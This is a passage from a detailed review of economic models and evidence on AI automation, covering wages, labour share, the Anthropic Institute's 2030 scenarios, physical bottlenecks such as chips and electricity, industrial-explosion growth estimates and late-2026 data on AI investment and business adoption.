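| 10% | 44% | 2.8 | 1.29 |
| 30% | 60% | 3.9 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 71% | 4.6 | 1.31 |
| 90% | 93% | 5.6 | 1.16 |
| 100% | 100% | 5.8 | 1.07 |

Wages rise by a third and then lose most of that gain. With the baseline values, the wage depends only on output per physical worker:

wage = constant × (Y ÷ number of physical workers)^(1/σ)

At first, output grows faster than the physical workforce, but between 50 and 90 percent automation, output rises by 21 percent while the physical workforce grows by 30 percent. More people share the same buildings and tools, so each extra worker adds less and the wage falls.

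This rise and fall depends on the model's assumptions. Kording and Marinescu chose two of the model's weights to illustrate it, and with b at 0.35 instead of 0.2, wages rise throughout. The baseline also holds the amount of AI and physical capital fixed. When they instead let AI capital double every 6 or 24 months during a five-year period of automation, wages don't fall. If the two sectors are substitutes (σ = 1.33) and AI capital doubles every 24 months, wages do fall for a time, but they grow without limit after full automation.

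The baseline also fits today's economy poorly. Kording and Marinescu suggest that information technology had automated about 14 percent of intelligence tasks by 2018. At that level, nearly half of workers in the model are in the physical sector, while Kording and Marinescu estimate the actual share at 30 percent, based on a survey of job requirements.

The gains from AI can be large even if they saturate. With the baseline values, unlimited AI would eventually raise output about eighteenfold and wages about sevenfold, even without any new buildings or physical machines. The limit is this high partly because the intelligence sector starts with about three quarters of all spending. Jones and Tonetti assumed that cognitive work was a third of the economy, and found that an unlimited amount of it would raise output by only half.

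### Could physical bottlenecks keep people employed?

In the Brookings model, displaced workers can always move into physical jobs because AI never automates them. Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, including physical work, which it would do by controlling machines. He also assumes that computing power grows without limit.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing, or its value rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, sheltering people and maintaining infrastructure. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics, can stay the same size while everything else grows.

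In this model, AI eventually does all bottleneck work, including physical work. If people did all the wiring, growth would make wiring more and more valuable until it was worth using computing power to automate it. People may keep doing some supplementary work indefinitely, because its value never rises enough to justify the computing power.

People can also keep working alongside AI in bottleneck jobs, but at a wage equal to the value of the computing power they save. If AI needs $30 worth of computing to do an hour of plumbing, a plumber can earn $30 an hour. Total wages are at least as high as before AI, but labour's share of income falls towards zero. Thompson and colleagues doubt that workers would benefit so reliably, partly because the owners of AI could gain enough political power to change how income is divided.

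A stronger claim is that physical bottlenecks could preserve labour's share of income. Bara (2025) argues this in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, which extends Restrepo's model by assuming that physical tasks need far more computing power than cognitive ones, and that AI can't do some essential physical tasks at any cost. In this model, workers permanently keep half of all income if cognitive and physical work each account for half of the value of output and the elasticity of substitution between them is one.

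That result requires either that automating physical work take infinite computing power or that computing power have a ceiling. In Bara's numerical example, the requirement is finite, and automating an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as automating an hour of cognitive work. With computing power growing by 22 percent a year, AI can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92, when labour's share of income falls to zero. If computing power doubled every year instead, the two dates would come after about 3 and 27 years. Bara defends the assumption of an infinite requirement by citing limits on energy and real-time control in robotics. A very large but finite requirement is more plausible, because human bodies do this work on the energy from a few meals a day.

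Physical bottlenecks could therefore keep people employed and well paid for decades, but the models give little reason to expect the bottlenecks to protect labour's share of income forever.

### The Anthropic scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues consider a much shorter period. Their model, published by the Anthropic Institute in September 2026, stops at 2030, largely because it leaves out rapid progress in robotics.

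They divide workers into two groups. The cognitive group covers management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of US workers. The other group covers all remaining occupations, including cooks, cleaners, drivers and electricians. AI directly affects only the cognitive group. Because the split follows official occupation codes, surgeons, schoolteachers and registered nurses count as cognitive workers. Yet Anthropic's guide names nursing as one of the less exposed jobs that displaced programmers might move into.

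The model uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks. It uses the same figure between AI and human versions of a single task, so a contract review by AI is a poor substitute for one by a person. That figure seems low for routine work, but its effect is limited because the speed at which firms switch to AI is set by assumption and doesn't increase when AI gets cheaper.

Five inputs describe AI in each scenario:

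- the share of tasks it can affect
- how often firms use it for those tasks
- how much it saves each time
- how much of its use replaces workers instead of assisting them
- how many new human tasks appear for each task it automates

Multiplying the first two gives the share of all work done with AI, which is about 1.4 percent in mid-2026. The table shows the results at the start of 2030. Percentages with a plus or minus sign are differences from the path the economy would take without AI.

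| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that work in which AI replaces workers | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in all other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
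| Total labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, much of the extra GDP comes from added capital, because firms replace workers with it and the capital stock ends 56 percent larger than without AI. The number of cognitive jobs falls by 21.5 percent from its mid-2026 level. Electricians' wages rise even though AI doesn't make them any faster in this model, because demand for wiring grows as the economy gets richer and few programmers can retrain quickly.

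Workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, while capital income is 81 percent higher. The economy's total gain is nearly three times what cognitive workers lose. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transfers of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined, could make up for those losses.

Growth of 15 percent couldn't last long in this model. It comes from AI's share of work rising from 1.4 to 30 percent in three and a half years, and that share can't exceed 62 percent, the portion of all work that is cognitive.

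The 11.5 percent fall in cognitive wages depends on how quickly pay adjusts. In the baseline, half the gap between actual and market-clearing pay closes each year. If pay adjusted immediately, cognitive wages would end 42 percent lower than without AI, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If it adjusted very slowly, wages would end 3 percent higher than without AI, and 24 percent would be unemployed. The finding that cognitive workers lose heavily, through lower wages or unemployment, is more secure than the 11.5 percent figure.

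### How easily the economy can add capital

The supply of capital determines how workers and owners divide the gains. If data centres and other equipment are scarce, their owners can charge more, which leaves less for wages. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the price of renting capital. They also tested other values:

| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its rental price | GDP, substantial | Average wage, substantial | GDP, extreme | Average wage, extreme |
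|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +6.4% | −1.6% | +21.3% | −9.2% |
| 3% (baseline) | +8.3% | +2.1% | +32.4% | +9.7% |
| 6% | +9.1% | +3.7% | +37.2% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited | +10.0% | +5.6% | +43.3% | +30.1% |

GDP rises substantially in every row, but when capital responds weakly, the average wage falls below what it would be without AI. Anthropic's guide reports that average wages rise in all three scenarios, which is true only of the baseline and the rows below it. The baseline value is also fairly generous. Korinek and colleagues say it is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They defend it by arguing that most of the new capital is computing equipment, which investors around the world finance and builders can install within a year or two. If shortages of chips or electricity slowed that construction, the 1 percent row could be more accurate.

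### What Americans expect

The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults for the project in August 2026 so the scenarios could be compared with public opinion. The questions covered what AI will be able to do, how often people will use it, how much time it saves, whether it will work alone, and how long displaced workers will need to find a new occupation. The answers on that last topic determined how easily displaced workers change occupation in the model. The survey didn't ask about new human tasks, so that input stayed at its value in the substantial scenario.

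The median respondent expects AI to match a skilled professional at six of eight listed tasks by 2030. The tasks range from writing routine business emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. 39 percent of respondents expect AI to make such a discovery by 2030, while 40 percent say it never will. The median answers also imply that people will use AI for 40 percent of the tasks it can do, that it will cut the time spent on suitable tasks by about a third, and that a displaced worker will need about eight months to find a new job.

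Korinek and colleagues ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered all five questions about 2030. In the median result, GDP was 8.6 percent above the path without AI, close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of results ranged from 3 to 19 percent. Anthropic's guide gives the typical figure as 10 percent. Respondents didn't forecast GDP themselves, so these numbers combine their views on AI with the model's assumptions.

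Another answer from the same survey suggests a smaller effect. When asked what share of their own hours AI could handle about as well as they could by 2030, workers in cognitive occupations gave a median of 27 percent. Their answers about the eight listed tasks implied 71 percent. With the lower figure, AI could handle about 17 percent of all tasks, less than in even the modest scenario. The extra GDP would be only about 3 percent, since it rises roughly in proportion to that share. Workers may underestimate the threat to their own jobs, but they also know about parts of those jobs that a short list of tasks leaves out.

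### Why research adds so little, and what the model omits

Faster research adds almost nothing to growth in the scenarios. Korinek and colleagues assume that research spending rises with GDP, so in the extreme scenario the research budget ends up about a third larger than it would have been without AI. That increase would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10 percent, but this takes decades. By 2030, the stock is only 0.6 percent larger.

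Two assumptions keep this effect small. The first is that research uses the same mix of cognitive and physical work as the rest of the economy, so physical tasks hold it back. The second is that new ideas don't improve AI, so if AI systems speed up AI research, the benefit appears only in the assumed savings on each task. The model therefore can't produce the singularities that Aghion and colleagues describe, or the explosive research-driven acceleration in Davidson and colleagues' paper, which Korinek also co-wrote. Korinek and colleagues say their estimate is probably a lower bound, and more than one outside reviewer thought it might be too low.

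The model also omits the effect of job losses on demand. Displaced workers would probably spend less, which could cause layoffs in restaurants and shops that AI hasn't touched. The model assumes that all firms adopt AI equally well, so none gains customers by moving faster than its rivals. It also assumes that workers who change occupation earn the full wage of their new group immediately, which understates the losses of an experienced manager who starts again as an apprentice. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* adds political obstacles to the list, such as opposition to data centres or demands to pause AI development.

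Some omissions make the growth figures too low. For example, they exclude any faster improvement in how well the machines that firms had in 2024 do the tasks they were already doing, although Jones and Tonetti trace much of past productivity growth to this kind of improvement.

Leaving out robotics affects the projections for both growth and wages. Robots that could wire buildings or care for patients would ease the shortage of physical labour and let output grow faster. They would also compete with the electricians and care workers whose wages rise by a third in the extreme scenario, and displaced cognitive workers would have fewer jobs to move into.

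## How growth would reach factories, energy and construction

Korinek and colleagues leave robots out of their scenarios for 2030, but only robots could turn cheap cognitive work into very large amounts of physical output. Physical output would probably grow in stages. AI would first direct human workers better, robots would then replace those workers, and eventually robots and factories would build more robots and factories. The last stage is often called an industrial explosion, because industry could then build its own workforce.

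The first stage could bring a large but one-time gain in physical output. Suppose a building crew loses a quarter of its day to late materials, unclear plans and rework. AI that prevented all of this would raise the crew's output by a third. Displaced office workers could also move to physical work. If half of the 62 percent of US workers in cognitive occupations did so, the physical workforce would grow by about 80 percent. Together, the two changes would multiply physical output by about 2.4, provided the newcomers had tools and learned the work.

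Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects the second stage to follow soon after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, argues that a system able to do every remote job could also control a robot. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated through machines, so the hardware can do skilled work under competent control. These examples are better evidence of the hardware's dexterity than of its speed or cost. Remote manipulators still need paid operators, so firms have mostly used them where people couldn't go.

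Robots themselves may be cheap. Binder estimates that a humanoid robot made in the same volumes as cars would cost tens of thousands of dollars. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour would save about $5,000 a week and pay for itself in six weeks. At a quarter of a person's speed, it would take about half a year, which is still quick for industrial equipment.

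### How fast industry could copy itself

If a set of robots, factories, mines and power stations can build a complete copy of itself in a year, and each copy can do the same, the number of sets doubles every year and reaches 1,024 after ten years. A robot's payback time is a poor guide to how long it takes to copy the whole set, because building and running more robots requires steel, chips and electricity, and the industries that supply them have to grow too.

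Binder estimates the copying time from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and companion tables, which record the equipment and buildings each industry holds. Suppose an economy makes only machines and power stations, in equal amounts by value. Machine makers need equipment worth one year of their output, and power-station builders need equipment worth two years of theirs. The whole economy then needs equipment worth 1.5 years of output. If it reinvests everything and new equipment starts work at once, it doubles every 12.5 months (1.5 years × 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2).

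The mathematician John von Neumann developed a method for finding the fastest possible growth rate of an economy with any number of industries. Binder applies it to 2017 data on 402 US industries and finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction times are included. Robots and computer chips make up so little of total output that a tenfold rise in their cost would barely affect the doubling time. If people consumed half of the output instead of reinvesting it, output would double every 20 months. *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview with Binder by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes roughly annual doubling as possible even under heavy regulation.

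This is much faster than the simplest growth model suggests. With the figures used earlier for a fully automated economy, even if all output were saved, the economy would grow only 28 percent a year, doubling in a little under three years. The difference probably arises because Binder's economy makes machinery, materials, energy and factories, and can do without most of the houses, shops and offices that make up much of a country's capital today.

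For the same reason, doubling physical output isn't the same as doubling GDP. Binder doesn't convert one into the other, since the prices of manufactured goods would collapse and the Baumol effect would shift spending towards services such as childcare. Binder is right that this doesn't affect how fast industry can expand, but it matters for the forecasts of 30 percent growth in earlier sections.

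The fastest rate also applies only once the economy has the right mix of equipment. Today it has many restaurants and few robot factories. Binder modelled the transition with a simplified table of 71 sectors and found that total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions of robots within a few years. Investors would bid against one another for machine tools and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first, and factories might employ more people.

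Some tasks might resist automation for longer. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labour. That assumes nearly everyone could learn the remaining task and would be willing to do it.

Robin Hanson's *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, published on Overcoming Bias, divides the human past into three eras of growth. Output doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial era. Each transition took less time than one doubling in the era before it. If that happened again, the next transition would take less than 15 years. But two transitions are very little evidence for a pattern, and both happened without the building permits that construction requires today.

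### What one slow input does

Power stations slowed the two-industry economy above because they needed more equipment. But the economy could still grow faster by investing more in them, so they only raised the average amount of equipment needed. An input that can't expand faster at any price slows growth much more.

Suppose robots and factories could double every year, but they need an irreplaceable input whose supply doubles only every five years. At the start, that supply is four times what industry needs.

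| Year | Robots and factories, if nothing else limits them | Output the slow input can support | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.6 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.3 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 32 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 | 16 |

After two and a half years, the slow input starts to limit growth, which falls from 100 percent a year to 15 percent. If engineers found a way to use half as much of the input, the fast phase would last 15 months longer. To return to yearly doubling, they would have to find a substitute or a way to produce the input faster.

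Even the slow input in this example grows quickly by ordinary standards. In *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) forecasts that world electricity use will rise by 3.8 percent in 2027. At that pace, it would double in about 19 years.

### Chips

Computer chips are the first physical input an intelligence explosion would need more of. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop is likely to be automated first and has the shortest delays, because each round requires only training a new model. Chip production comes last because expanding it means building new chip factories, or fabs. If software improvements alone can't sustain an explosion, adding better chip designs might be enough. If not, AI progress would depend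 on how quickly new fabs could be built.

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth was faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold, when the first rush for AI chips began. In November, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as the year before. As long as such improvements continue, a chip shortage limits AI less than the number of chips suggests.

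Parts of the supply chain already lag behind demand. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, will probably last until at least the end of 2027, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. More investment can get the next memory factory built sooner, but not soon enough to fill this year's orders.

### Electricity and grid connections

In November 2026, the IEA projected that data centres would use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). They used 485 TWh in 2025, so their use would double in just under five years, about as fast as the slow input in the table. Use by data centres built mainly for AI would triple.

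Computing power can grow faster than the electricity supply only if chips become more efficient. If AI's electricity use triples in five years, as the IEA projects, it will grow about 25 percent a year. If computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, each kilowatt-hour would have to deliver about twice as much computing every year. Otherwise, either chip sales would slow or AI would need more electricity than the IEA projects. Software improvements also reduce the energy needed for each task. The IEA estimates that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, although newer uses such as video and agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text.

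The difficulty in powering data centres is delivering a lot of electricity to a few places, not a worldwide shortage. The IEA expects global electricity consumption to rise by 2,100 TWh between 2025 and 2027, four times the increase from data centres by 2030. Fewer than 100 large AI sites are planned, with a combined demand of about 50 gigawatts (GW), roughly Britain's peak demand. Eastmoney (2026), a Chinese financial news site, reports from the same IEA outlook that in some of the main markets, planned data centres would need more power than the whole market now uses at its peak. Morales (2026) concludes in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that the bottleneck is power grids, not AI chips.

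Much of the delay comes from waiting for a grid connection. Projects totalling more than 2,500 GW are in the queue worldwide, including wind and solar farms, batteries and data centres, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The agency estimates that up to 1,600 GW of this, nearly two thirds, could connect in the near term if regulators allowed more flexible connections and grid operators installed equipment that lets existing lines carry more power. A flexible connection might, for example, require a data centre to cut its consumption during the few hours a year when the grid is full.

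Some developers are avoiding the queue for a grid connection by building gas-fired power stations next to their data centres. About a fifth of these projects in the United States have started clearing land or building. To supply power reliably, the projects need 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data centre uses. Gas turbines are now scarce too, because orders rose by 70 percent in 2025. The IEA doubts that this route is always faster, and expects it to supply 15 to 27 GW by 2030.

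An industrial explosion would need far more electricity than data centres do. If the whole world followed the path Binder calculates for US industry, it would have to double its electricity generation in four years, adding about seven times as much per year as it does now.

| What grows | Time to double | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the largest AI data centre | 7 months | Record since August 2024 |
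| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 9 months | Sales since 2024 |
| Electricity used by AI data centres | 3.2 years | IEA projection to 2030 |
| Electricity used by all data centres | 4.8 years | IEA projection to 2030 |
| Electricity generation in an industrial explosion | 4 years, then 2 | Binder's model |
| World electricity use | 19 years | IEA forecast for 2027 |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's tracking of individual sites. Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, had the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2024 and twice that five months later. A company with enough money can build very quickly at one site, but building that fast at many sites at once is harder because they compete for the same transformers and electricians.

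### Minerals, land and permits

Mining makes up only about 1 percent of output in Binder's automated economy. If minerals became ten times as expensive to extract, total costs would rise by about 9 percent, which would hardly slow growth. Binder expects a serious shortage only of oil, and only after the economy has grown severalfold. At today's costs, replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen the economy's doubling time from about one year to closer to two.

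Minerals' small share of spending is good evidence that they are plentiful, but weaker evidence that their supply can double every year. A mine needs exploration, permits, roads and power before it produces anything. A shortage of one metal can also stop a factory that spends almost nothing on it. The IEA notes that a few producers, notably in China, supply critical inputs for advanced power electronics, and that governments have already restricted trade in some of these inputs.

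Land alone is unlikely to stop growth. If land earns 5 percent of income and every other input expands a hundredfold, output still rises 79-fold under the standard assumption of an elasticity of substitution of one. Sites with a grid connection, water and willing neighbours are much scarcer than land. Communities increasingly oppose data centres, and the IEA reports that the wave of applications is straining planning systems.

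Binder accepts that regulation will slow the build-out but doubts that regulation can stop it, because factories can move to another US state if one bans the robots, and a country that refuses them falls behind its rivals. This is a strong reason to doubt that a permanent worldwide ban would hold, but a weaker reason to dismiss delays, since every place that welcomes a factory still has to approve its power lines. Binder calls a few years of delay a "rounding error" next to the uncertainty about whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. But those years could determine whether an existing firm has time to retrain its staff and replace its equipment.

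### The time that building and testing take

Construction delays slow compound growth less than one might expect. Suppose working capital produces its own value in new capital each year, nothing wears out, and each new plant takes a fixed number of years to build. The long-run growth rate is then the solution of:

growth rate = e^(−growth rate × delay)

| Years to build new capital | Time to double | Share of capital still under construction |
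|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 months | 0% |
| 1 | 15 months | 43% |
| 2 | 20 months | 57% |
| 5 | 31 months | 73% |

Even with a five-year delay, capital grows 30 percent a year, doubling every 31 months. But plants begun in the first year produce nothing until the sixth, so growth could be explosive in the long run and still add very little output in the first few years. Investors would also have to keep paying for a huge amount of unfinished construction, which could halt if they lost confidence.

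Experiments cause a different kind of delay. A test that runs a turbine part for 10,000 hours takes nearly 14 months, however many engineers are available to analyse it. AI can run more tests in parallel and replace some with simulations, but many improvements depend on the results of earlier tests. Binder assumes that the robots only copy existing technology, so the estimate doesn't include this delay. Industry could therefore expand quickly with known designs while better reactors and chips arrived more slowly.

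### What Epoch AI's GATE model adds

GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, is the Epoch AI growth model mentioned earlier. It connects the growth of computing power to the rest of the economy. As *GATE* (2025), the technical paper, explains, it has three parts:

1. Investment buys chips and data centres, and pays for research that makes hardware and software more efficient.
2. Some of the computing power trains larger models, which can do a larger share of tasks. The rest runs "digital workers" on the tasks AI can already do.
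3. Digital workers, people, ordinary capital and land produce output, and part of it pays for the next round of investment.

The model calculates the investment that would give people the most valuable consumption over time. Because this calculation takes future returns into account, spending on AI is heavy before AI produces much. Tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6 on the default settings.

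GATE represents physical delays as an extra cost of building in a hurry:

extra cost ÷ basic cost = a × growth of the capital stock ÷ 2

Here a is roughly the number of years the economy would need to double its capital without serious strain. If a is two, expanding the capital stock by 10 percent in a year adds 10 percent to the cost, and doubling it in a year adds 100 percent. This assumes that faster construction is always possible at some price, which is reasonable for overtime and express freight but not for a transmission line that needs the consent of 300 landowners.

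On its default settings, the model projected that the world economy would grow 23 percent in 2027. Epoch AI called this extremely unlikely when it published the result in 2025, and with 2027 only weeks away, nothing suggests otherwise. The model also calculated that the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. The largest technology companies' total capital spending that year was a little over $400 billion.

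Epoch AI then added three obstacles to its model: uncertainty among investors, research benefits that AI companies can't capture, and workers who never change occupation. The first two reduced initial investment from 24 to 15 percent of world output. With all three, growth was still 12 percent a year once AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation. The result is robust to these obstacles, but they don't include planning disputes or shortages of electrical transformers.

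The most important omission in *GATE*, the need for robots, makes its early growth too fast. Epoch AI acknowledges in its announcement of the model (2025) that AI in it can replace people at any task without a robot, so the model skips the second stage of the path to physical output. But the model also leaves out progress in other technologies, which would raise growth. Epoch AI advises treating the results as a qualitative guide. Read that way, the useful prediction is the order of events, with investment surging first and output following over roughly a decade.

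### Would high returns clear the bottlenecks?

Optimists argue that every shortage makes its own solution profitable. If a data centre would earn $10 billion a year, its owner can pay several times the usual price for a turbine, finance a new turbine factory or move to a country with spare power. On this view, past shortages are a poor guide to future ones, because nobody had so much to gain from ending them. The fast construction at Colossus 1 and the rise in turbine orders fit this argument.

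The IEA's projections fit the pessimistic view, at least until 2030. Technology companies have increased their spending enormously, but the agency's central projection for data centres' electricity use has stayed close to the one it published in 2025. Bottlenecks in equipment, chips and approvals have made the faster scenarios less likely. Developers who avoided the queue for grid connections then faced a shortage of turbines.

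After 2030, the agency sees a possible upside, partly because current investment in energy equipment and chip factories will have begun to produce results. Both arguments could therefore be right about different periods. Money can expand factories for turbines, transformers and memory within several years, but it secures permits and local consent much less reliably. A change in the law can release a large amount of capacity at once, and a lawsuit can delay it indefinitely. Cheap robots would speed up construction but wouldn't shorten these legal delays.

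Suppliers of scarce equipment would gain before most of industry. The IEA examined share prices since the launch of ChatGPT and found that AI had not generally raised the value of energy companies, because data centres are too small a part of their market. The exceptions included makers of gas turbines and electrical equipment, as well as some nuclear companies and energy start-ups.

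## Where the gains were showing by late 2026

AI adds to GDP in two ways. Companies that build it invest in data centres, chips and power equipment, and the part made domestically counts towards GDP immediately. Companies that use it add to GDP only if their workers or machines produce more. By late 2026, the investment was easy to see in US data, although it added much less to GDP than companies spent because so much of the equipment was imported. Productivity gains from using AI were hard to find outside a few industries.

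Carollo and other Federal Reserve economists published a broad review of the evidence on 12 November, though most of their analysis dates from June. They report that AI developers have grown fast enough to account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output, but that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. US productivity growth has risen in recent years, and they attribute most of the rise to causes that predate generative AI.

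### Spending on data centres

The value of planned new US data centres rose from almost $300 billion in 2024 to more than $1 trillion in 2025, according to 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the Federal Reserve paper. Plans take years to become spending. Based on projects announced by May 2026, the paper's middle scenario has data-centre investment passing $880 billion a year by the end of 2027. Shortages could delay this investment, since delivery times for some gas turbines have grown from two years to more than five.

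In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates how much all this has raised GDP. He puts current spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. Firms would have bought some of those computers anyway, so he counts only spending above the 2015 to 2022 trend. Spending rose above that trend in mid-2024, and the excess reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026.

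Most of the investment spending went abroad. When a US company buys a $100 server from Taiwan, investment rises by $100, but so do imports, which statisticians subtract, so US GDP stays the same. Furman assumes that imports make up about 90 percent of spending on computers, 80 percent on communications equipment and 10 percent on construction, or 75 percent overall. The remaining quarter is worth about 0.3 percent of GDP.

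Furman then ran the boom through FRB/US, the model of the US economy that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting. The model adds indirect effects, such as construction workers spending their wages and the central bank raising interest rates in response. A second run added the rise in share prices, which makes shareholders richer and leads them to spend more. Seven companies account for about two fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's launch.

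| Furman's simulation | GDP | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Building boom alone, third quarter of 2026 | +0.3% | −0.1 points |
| Building boom and stock market gains, now | +0.6% | −0.3 points |
| Boom alone, levelling off at 1.6% of GDP, end of 2028 | +0.45% | −0.25 points |
| Boom alone, growing by 0.5% of GDP a year, end of 2028 | +0.7% | −0.35 points |

These are one-off differences in the level of GDP. A 0.6 percent difference spread over the two years or so since the boom began adds less than 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. The simulation excludes productivity gains. Furman thinks a small gain has begun, but calls the signs debatable: "If you squint, you can see signs of it".

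The import share is the least certain input. Carollo and colleagues put it at about half, which would leave 0.65 percent of GDP in the country instead of 0.3. Furman thinks the trade data instead point to a share above 75 percent. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), by Soto, Thieu and Allen, three other Federal Reserve economists, uses a wider definition of the boom that includes software and power facilities. It finds that the boom contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 to early 2026, but that the contribution swung from quarter to quarter as imports surged and fell back.

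The boom may also have displaced other investment. The US economy was already near full employment, so the extra demand pushes up interest rates and competes for the same builders. By Furman's figures, private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Over the past year, construction of factories fell by 22 percent and of offices by 13 percent, after adjusting for costs. Some of these declines would have happened without AI. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) describes data centres pushing interest rates up while weaker housing investment offsets the pressure.

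### Memory chips and other prices

US consumer prices for audio, video, photographic and computing equipment had been falling by about 3 percent a year, but they rose by nearly 8 percent in the 12 months to March 2026. 金融界 lists memory chips, storage devices and circuit boards among the goods behind the rise. Software prices also rose, perhaps because companies were passing on the cost of new AI features.

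Since January 2025, inflation has been about 5 percentage points higher in the consumer categories most exposed to data centres than in the category with median exposure. Carollo and colleagues find the effect modest but large enough to raise headline inflation.

Memory is a good component to watch for shortages because few companies make it. Samsung and SK Hynix supply roughly 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the standard type of memory chip, so Soto and colleagues use South Korean export prices as a timely measure of what AI developers pay. Meanwhile, processors have been getting cheaper per unit of computing power. A shortage of one component can therefore slow the fall in AI costs without stopping it.

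All these increases come from building AI. Using it should lower prices, because firms that need less labour for each contract or line of code can charge less. The Minneapolis Fed considered this possible but had seen no evidence of it by August.

### Which businesses use AI

The Census Bureau produces the official measure of AI use by businesses, surveying about 200,000 US businesses every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tracks the results. In November 2025, 17.3 percent of businesses with employees had used AI in the previous two weeks. That share rose to 24.6 percent by early October 2026 and 25.0 percent in the two weeks to 1 November.

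That is slightly faster than businesses expected. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which covers the six months to early May, reports that between 20 and 23 percent of businesses expected to be using AI six months later.

Two changes in the survey's wording complicate the series. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10 percent said yes. It then asked about use in "any of its business functions", and the rate averaged about 18 percent by the end of the year, as TechInformed reports. Most of that increase came from the change in wording. Since October 2026, following an executive order, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, wondered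 whether the new term would confuse respondents. The first two results under the new wording, 24.2 and 25.0 percent, show little sign of confusion.

AI use varies across sectors roughly as one would expect if cognitive work changes first. In the Census figures to early May, the information sector led with 39.7 percent, followed by finance and insurance with 33.9 percent. By November, information, finance and professional services were close to 50 percent in a Goldman Sachs tracker. Health care and social assistance was at 25.3 percent, almost exactly the national average, but nursing and residential care homes used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services. Agriculture, transport and construction ranked lowest in last winter's national figures, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*.

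The national rate of AI use counts small and large firms equally, but large firms are more likely to use AI. In the six surveys to early October, 40.7 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 21.1 percent of those with five to nine. Weighting firms by employment raised last winter's national rate from 18 to about 32 percent (JBizNews, 2026).

Other measures give much higher numbers. The payments company Ramp found that 55.9 percent of the businesses in its data paid for an AI product in September 2026, and nearly nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organisation used AI regularly. Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that these figures measure different things in different groups. Ramp's data cover only businesses that use its payment services, and more than a third of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations with over $1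 billion in revenue.

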